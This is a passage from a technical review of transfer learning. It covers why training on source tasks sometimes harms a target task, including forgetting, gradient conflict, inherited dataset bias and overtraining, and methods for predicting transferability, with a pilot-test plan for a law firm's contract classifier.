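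Too much task variety has also hurt learning in a different setting. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, trained simulated agents by trial and error on ten sets of tasks in sequence. With more varied tasks, agents started each new set closer to the success rate they had reached on the last one. But success on the tenth set reached 94% with 16 maps and 16 task structures per set, and only 81% with 256 of each. The same pattern appeared with larger networks and in another simulated world, though the researchers note that much larger networks might behave differently.

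*Extrapolation by Association* found transfer between related tasks in fine-tuned language models as well as in small networks trained from scratch. Training on ordinary text also helped a model with 360 million weights: the longer it had trained on text, the better it handled long inputs on a synthetic task after fine-tuning. A language model may depend less on any one source task than Meng and colleagues' networks depended on the successor task, because it has already learned something useful from text.

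Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, tested synthetic tasks in a more practical setting. He kept 70% of a model's training data as ordinary Python code and divided the rest among a set of coding instructions, 12 synthetic tasks resembling code and 15 synthetic tasks from the research literature. With more training on a task, the model improved at 10 of the 12 code-like tasks but only 4 of the 15 from the literature. The tasks the model learned most easily were not the ones that most improved its code. Synthetic tasks helped when they made up a limited share of the mixture, but data closer to the target mattered more. When Rubin let a scheduler favour whichever tasks were improving fastest, the mixture moved away from the proportions that helped most.

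## Why transfer fails, and whether failure can be predicted

Training on source tasks lowered the target score in several of the experiments above. Sequence-labelling datasets hurt question answering, instruction tuning made T5 harder to fine-tune on new tasks, and a robot's pre-trained critic fell behind one that started from random weights. Researchers have proposed at least five causes. These causes imply different fixes, so a developer can partly tell them apart by checking which fixes work.

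| Possible cause | What should happen if it is the real one |
|---|---|
| The target needs features that no source task required | More data on the same source tasks does not help. Fine-tuning the encoder helps, and so does one new source task that uses the missing feature. |
| Training on labelled tasks overwrote useful earlier knowledge | The harm grows with the length of that training. Mixing in data from the earlier stage reduces it. |
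| Source tasks pull the shared weights in conflicting directions | Tasks do worse together than alone, and the result changes with the balance between them. |
| The source data contain a misleading pattern | Average accuracy may look normal, but errors cluster on target examples that break the pattern. |
| Long pre-training made the network harder to adapt | An earlier checkpoint does better after adaptation, although the final one does better before it. |

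### Missing features

Performance on predecessor dropped 56 points when Meng and colleagues removed successor from the source tasks, which is the most direct evidence of a missing feature.

Large collections of real tasks have similar gaps. *ZeroPrompt* (2022) trained a language model on up to 1,000 tasks from commercial products and tested it on new tasks without examples. Adding product tasks improved results on new types of product task. On public datasets, it helped with some problems, such as working out what a user wants, but not others, such as sentiment analysis, and the average did not rise steadily. The researchers suspect that product and public tasks are distributed differently, but they did not identify what was missing from the training tasks.

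Missing features explain why training on source tasks fails to help a self-supervised encoder, but not why it makes the encoder worse. If the encoder already had a feature the target task needs, something in the labelled training must have removed it.

### Overwritten knowledge

Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*, deliberately made models forget some of their pre-training knowledge because they suspected it interfered with learning a new task. The suspected harm comes from knowledge the model keeps, not knowledge it loses through overwriting, but one of their controls is directly relevant to overwriting.

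Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers questions from a task it is supposed to forget. Its own answers stand in for what it knows, because the original training data are usually unavailable.
2. The researchers score each answer by how far learning it would move the weights from the best weights for the target task. Weights that matter most to the target count most.
3. During fine-tuning, the model trains on seven target examples for every high-scoring answer, and it trains on that answer in reverse, so that it becomes less likely to produce it.

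The loss for one such group is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{7}\mathcal{L}(x_i)-\beta\,\mathcal{L}(x^{u})$$

where the $x_i$ are target examples, $x^u$ is the answer to forget and $\beta$ is 0.05 or 0.1. The minus sign makes the model worse at $x^u$.

Researchers tested a language model of about one billion weights on five sets of questions (maths, elementary science, sentiment, dentistry and psychology). Making the model forget one subject while learning another raised accuracy in 18 of 20 pairings. Making it forget the other four subjects together raised average accuracy from 39.1% to 40.9%. The gain is small, and the researchers say they cannot fully explain how the different kinds of knowledge interact.

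The control applied the same amount of forgetting before fine-tuning instead of during it. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 20 pairings. After forgetting maths, the model scored about 15% on science questions instead of 43%, and after forgetting all four other subjects it scored about 11%. One pass of fine-tuning on science questions did not restore what the model had lost, presumably because the subjects share general skills such as reading a question and reasoning in steps.

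Training in reverse is much more destructive than ordinary training on labelled tasks, so the control shows that losing knowledge can ruin later adaptation, but not that pre-finetuning usually loses that much. Better evidence on ordinary training comes from Mueller and colleagues, who found that mixing raw web text into instruction tuning removed much of its harm to fine-tuning.

### Conflict over the shared weights

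If two tasks' gradients point in opposite directions, a training step that helps one task hurts the other. The usual measure of this conflict is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, looked for conflict between tasks in a metal alloy dataset with 52,388 measurements of electrical resistivity, 800 of hardness and 840 labels for whether an alloy is amorphous (has no regular crystal structure). A separate network for each task predicted 89.7% of the variation in resistivity and 83.2% of the variation in hardness ($R^2$). A single network with a shared encoder and a head per task predicted 84.2% and 72.4%, although its loss counted each hardness error 65 times to make up for the small dataset. A more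 elaborate joint network found more of the amorphous alloys (72% against 62%), which Kang counts as a benefit of joint training. But its AUC was slightly lower, so it may mainly have labelled more alloys amorphous.

Kang then kept all the hardness data and varied the amount of resistivity data in the joint training:

| Resistivity measurements | Hardness, $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.830 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 |
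| 10,000 | 0.845 |
| 25,000 | 0.756 |
| 52,388 | 0.668 |

The same two tasks work well together with 5,000 resistivity measurements but badly with 50,000. Imbalance therefore accounts for most of the harm, as Kang concludes.

Kang also argues that resistivity and hardness depend on an alloy's composition through different kinds of formula, which in theory would set their gradients 66 to 75 degrees apart. The measurements support this less well. The cosine between the two gradients was −0.0002 on average, so the tasks neither helped nor opposed each other. The theoretical angle also assumes that hardness follows a power law, but in Kang's fits power-law features explained only 9% of the variation in hardness, while the kind of features that suit resistivity explained 85%.

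A method called PCGrad offers some evidence for conflict. When two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ have a negative dot product, it removes from $g_1$ the part that opposes $g_2$:

$$g_1\leftarrow g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2$$

In a version with milder task weights, PCGrad raised the hardness score from 0.761 to 0.855 and lowered the resistivity score from 0.874 to 0.852. The average cosine is so close to zero that PCGrad should have little gradient conflict to remove. Some individual steps may still have strong conflict, or PCGrad may have helped by reducing the dominance of the larger task.

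These results concern joint training, where the target task competes with the others for the same weights. In pre-training followed by adaptation, the source tasks compete without the target, so conflict can hurt the target only by producing a worse encoder. Kang ran one small test of the two-stage procedure, training an encoder on resistivity, freezing it and fitting a new head for hardness. This scored 0.860, compared with 0.868 for a network trained on hardness alone, and the difference was not significant. An encoder that never trained on hardness therefore supported nearly the same accuracy as one that did, which suggests that its features were adequate, although Kang concludes that resistivity features do not transfer. A frozen encoder with random weights would have been a useful comparison, since even that might do well with only 21 inputs per alloy.

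### Biased source data

Suppose "not" appears mostly in contradictions in the law firm's inference dataset. An encoder could learn to treat the word as a sign of contradiction and keep doing so on contracts, where it means something else.

Fine-tuning on a few examples may not correct such a habit, for a reason that is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Gradient descent changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove that it ends at

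$$\hat w = w^{*}_{\text{ref}}+\text{proj}_{\perp}\,w_{\text{init}}$$

Here $w^{*}_{\text{ref}}$ depends only on the fine-tuning data, and $\text{proj}_{\perp}\,w_{\text{init}}$ is the part of the starting weights in directions where those data do not vary. With 1,000 input features and 50 examples, the weights keep their pre-trained values in at least 950 directions. Pre-training therefore determines how the model treats inputs unlike the fine-tuning examples, and the examples determine the rest, including any misleading pattern they contain.

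To check this on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained image models on altered versions of ImageNet. Pre-training helped substantially when the test images were upside down or had tints that never appeared in training. It gave almost no protection when a coloured tint was correlated with the class in the training images but not in the test images. The researchers also compared 55 pre-trained models with 78 trained from scratch. Some pre-trained models did much better than expected on sketches of ImageNet objects, but none gained more than 1.80 points on a new test set that closely resembles the original photographs.

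Those experiments had biased fine-tuning data, so they show what pre-training cannot repair. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) put the bias in the source data instead. They added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, pre-trained a network on the modified dataset and adapted it to datasets without any squares. Adding a square to test images caused more mistakes in this network than in one pre-trained on clean images. The effect appeared with frozen encoders and was smaller when the whole network was fine-tuned.

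Ordinary ImageNet also has biases of this kind. It has a class for chain-link fences, while CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, does not. When Salman and colleagues laid a chain-link pattern over CIFAR-10 images, it skewed the predictions of a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, but not those of a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

Better target data can remove an inherited bias. When Salman and colleagues spread the yellow squares evenly over the target classes, fine-tuning the whole network removed the effect, but training with a frozen encoder removed only part of it. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) also found, in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct inherited biases, often with little loss of accuracy. But in few-shot work, 32 examples are unlikely to contain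 counterexamples to a pattern nobody has noticed.

A few carefully chosen examples can be enough to fine-tune a pre-trained model. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a network trained to recognise hair colour learns to rely on gender. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 photographs of women and made a copy of each with only the hair colour changed. A pre-trained model fine-tuned on these 64 images was accurate and much less dependent on gender than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, although it had seen no men during fine-tuning.

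### Networks that become harder to adapt

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes copies of OLMo-1B, a language model with one billion weights, saved at different points in pre-training. Before fine-tuning, later copies were always better. After instruction tuning, the copy pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) followed instructions up to 3% worse than the copy pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as the one pre-trained on 1.5 trillion. A model with seven billion weights showed no such drop with up to 3 trillion tokens.

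Springer and colleagues found that long pre-training makes a network fragile. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small networks, the damage grew with the length of pre-training. The damage from fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate grew in the same way. Past a certain point, the extra damage outweighs the gains from more pre-training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fragility to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of pre-training.

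A separate problem is loss of plasticity, which *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes in two forms. A network trained on a sequence of tasks may fail to fit the data from a new task, or it may fit them but do poorly on new inputs. According to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), earlier studies had left open whether loss of plasticity affects language models trained on many tasks in realistic text.

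Fragility is hard to separate from overwriting in practice because the same remedy works for both. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares moving gradually from the pre-training loss to the instruction-tuning loss with mixing a fixed share of pre-training data into fine-tuning. Both methods reduced the harm from overlong pre-training. The evidence comes from self-supervised pre-training, and nobody has shown the same fragility after long training on labelled source tasks.

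Developers still cannot safely choose a starting model by its score before fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares nine versions of a one-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on six reasoning datasets. The version that was best after pre-training was not always the best after fine-tuning.

### Forecasts from task similarity

Before 2020, the main rule for choosing a source task was to pick one with a lot of data. In 2020, two studies tested such rules on many pairs of tasks, training on one intermediate task between self-supervised pre-training and fine-tuning.

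Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, trained RoBERTa-large on each of 11 intermediate tasks and then on each of 10 target tasks, three times per pair. Only five of the 11 raised the average target score. Cosmos QA, a set of commonsense questions about blog posts, raised it most, by 2.6 points. Social IQA, also a set of commonsense questions, lowered it by 7.9 points, so a similar subject and format did not predict a similar result. QQP, a paraphrase dataset with 364,000 examples, lowered it by 7.1 points. Changing the number of examples in five intermediate tasks made no consistent difference.

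Some of the large losses come from runs in which training failed and the model did no better than guessing, so these averages combine moderate losses with occasional failures of this kind.

The researchers also fine-tuned every model on 25 small diagnostic tasks to find which skills carry over. Scores on the target tasks correlated strongly with scores on three diagnostics that require the model to detect altered sentences. These diagnostics resemble RoBERTa's pre-training, in which it learned to fill in hidden words. For two of the three, almost all of the correlation came from variation among the harmful intermediate tasks, which suggests that the models had forgotten part of their pre-training. The diagnostics may therefore help explain why transfer failed, but they work only after a model has been trained on the intermediate task.

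Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to predict which source task would most help a given target task in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*. They tested all pairs among 33 tasks with BERT. The best source task of the same type as the target raised the score by an average of 5.4% with the full target data and 47% with 1,000 target examples. Because they picked the best source after seeing the results, these figures are upper limits on what prediction could achieve.

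They compared three forecasts. The simplest ranks sources by size. The second averages BERT's features over all the texts in a dataset and ranks sources by how close their averages are to the target's. The third fine-tunes BERT on each task and records how strongly each part of the network affects the loss:

$$F_\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\bigr]^2$$

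Tasks that depend on the same parts of the network have similar lists $F_\theta$. The table gives the average rank, among 32 candidates, that each forecast assigned to the source that turned out to be best. Random ranking would give an average of 16.5.

| Target type (1,000 examples) | Dataset size | Similar text | Similar gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Question answering | 13.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
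| Sequence labelling | 20.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |

Task similarity helps predict which sources will transfer well, but a developer using the gradient forecast would still have to try several sources to find the best one. The forecast also missed some unexpected pairings. A dataset for training models to score the similarity of two sentences was the best source for six of 11 classification targets when source data were scarce, and neither similarity forecast explains why.

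### Newer methods and what they need

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Tasks Are Born Equal*, looked for source tasks that help in general by measuring how well training on each one transfers to the others, without using the test tasks. Training on a few key tasks, mostly question answering, worked better than training on the full collection, and removing those tasks hurt performance substantially. The models were tested on new tasks without any examples, so these are not few-shot results. The method also gives the same answer for every target, so it cannot be used to predict failure on an unusual one. In CrossFit, where models were fine-tuned on a few examples, classification and other source tasks had helped new classification tasks equally.

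The newest methods estimate the effect of single source examples. The exact effect of example $i$ from task $l$ on target $k$ is

$$\Delta=V_k(\text{trained on everything})-V_k(\text{trained without example } i)$$

where $V_k$ is the loss on held-out target data. If $\Delta$ is positive, the example does harm. Measuring this directly for the law firm's 300,000 source examples would take 300,000 extra training runs. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Relatedness in Multitask Learning via Data Attribution*, estimate it from one trained model by calculating how the best weights would shift if the example counted slightly less. A source example can affect the target only by changing the shared weights, which simplifies the calculation.

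On datasets small enough for retraining, the estimates agreed almost perfectly with the measured effects. On three larger image collections, selecting training data with the estimates consistently improved accuracy. The derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. The method also applies to joint training, so its estimates might not carry over to a two-stage procedure.

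| Method | What the developer needs from the target task |
|---|---|
| Size of the source dataset | Nothing |
| Key tasks | Nothing |
| Similar text | Unlabelled inputs |
| Similar gradients | Labelled examples and a model fine-tuned on them |
| Data attribution | Labelled held-out examples and a model trained on all the tasks together |

Methods that use no information about the target rank the sources the same way for every target. *Analysis and Prediction of NLP Models Via Task Embeddings* (2021) needs only a description of a new task to place it among 101 known ones. Text similarity is probably the most useful predictor before labelling starts, since it needs no labels and a law firm has plenty of unlabelled contracts. The image descriptors that Galan-Cuenca and colleagues used to choose a source likewise need only images. All these methods rank sources, but none reliably predicts whether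 the best source will beat a plain self-supervised encoder.

### What a pilot test can tell

The firm could test this more directly on the target task by fine-tuning a plain self-supervised encoder and a pre-finetuned one on its 32 clauses, then scoring both on 100 other labelled clauses. If the encoders already exist, labelling is almost the only expense.

Suppose the pre-finetuned model is right and the plain one wrong on 10% of clauses, and the reverse on 5%. The gain is 5 points, but its standard error with 100 test clauses is about 3.8 points, so the pilot could easily miss it. About 240 clauses would bring the standard error down to 2.5 points. A gain or loss of 30 points would be obvious with 100 clauses and probably visible with 32. A pilot of this size can identify a very bad or very good source collection, but it can't rank several reasonable ones.

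Before labelling anything, the firm could hold one labelled source task out of pre-training and use it as a stand-in for the target. The stand-in has thousands of test examples, so the firm can easily measure small differences. How useful the result is depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the real target.

If the pre-finetuned encoder performs worse, the firm can try the repairs in the table at the start of this section, such as using an earlier checkpoint, mixing some raw text into the source training, or fine-tuning the encoder instead of freezing it. Bias needs a different check, because randomly chosen test clauses may share the same misleading pattern. A lawyer could write a few dozen pairs of clauses that differ only in whether they limit liability, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did with hair colour. The firm could then see whether the model's answers change with the meaning.
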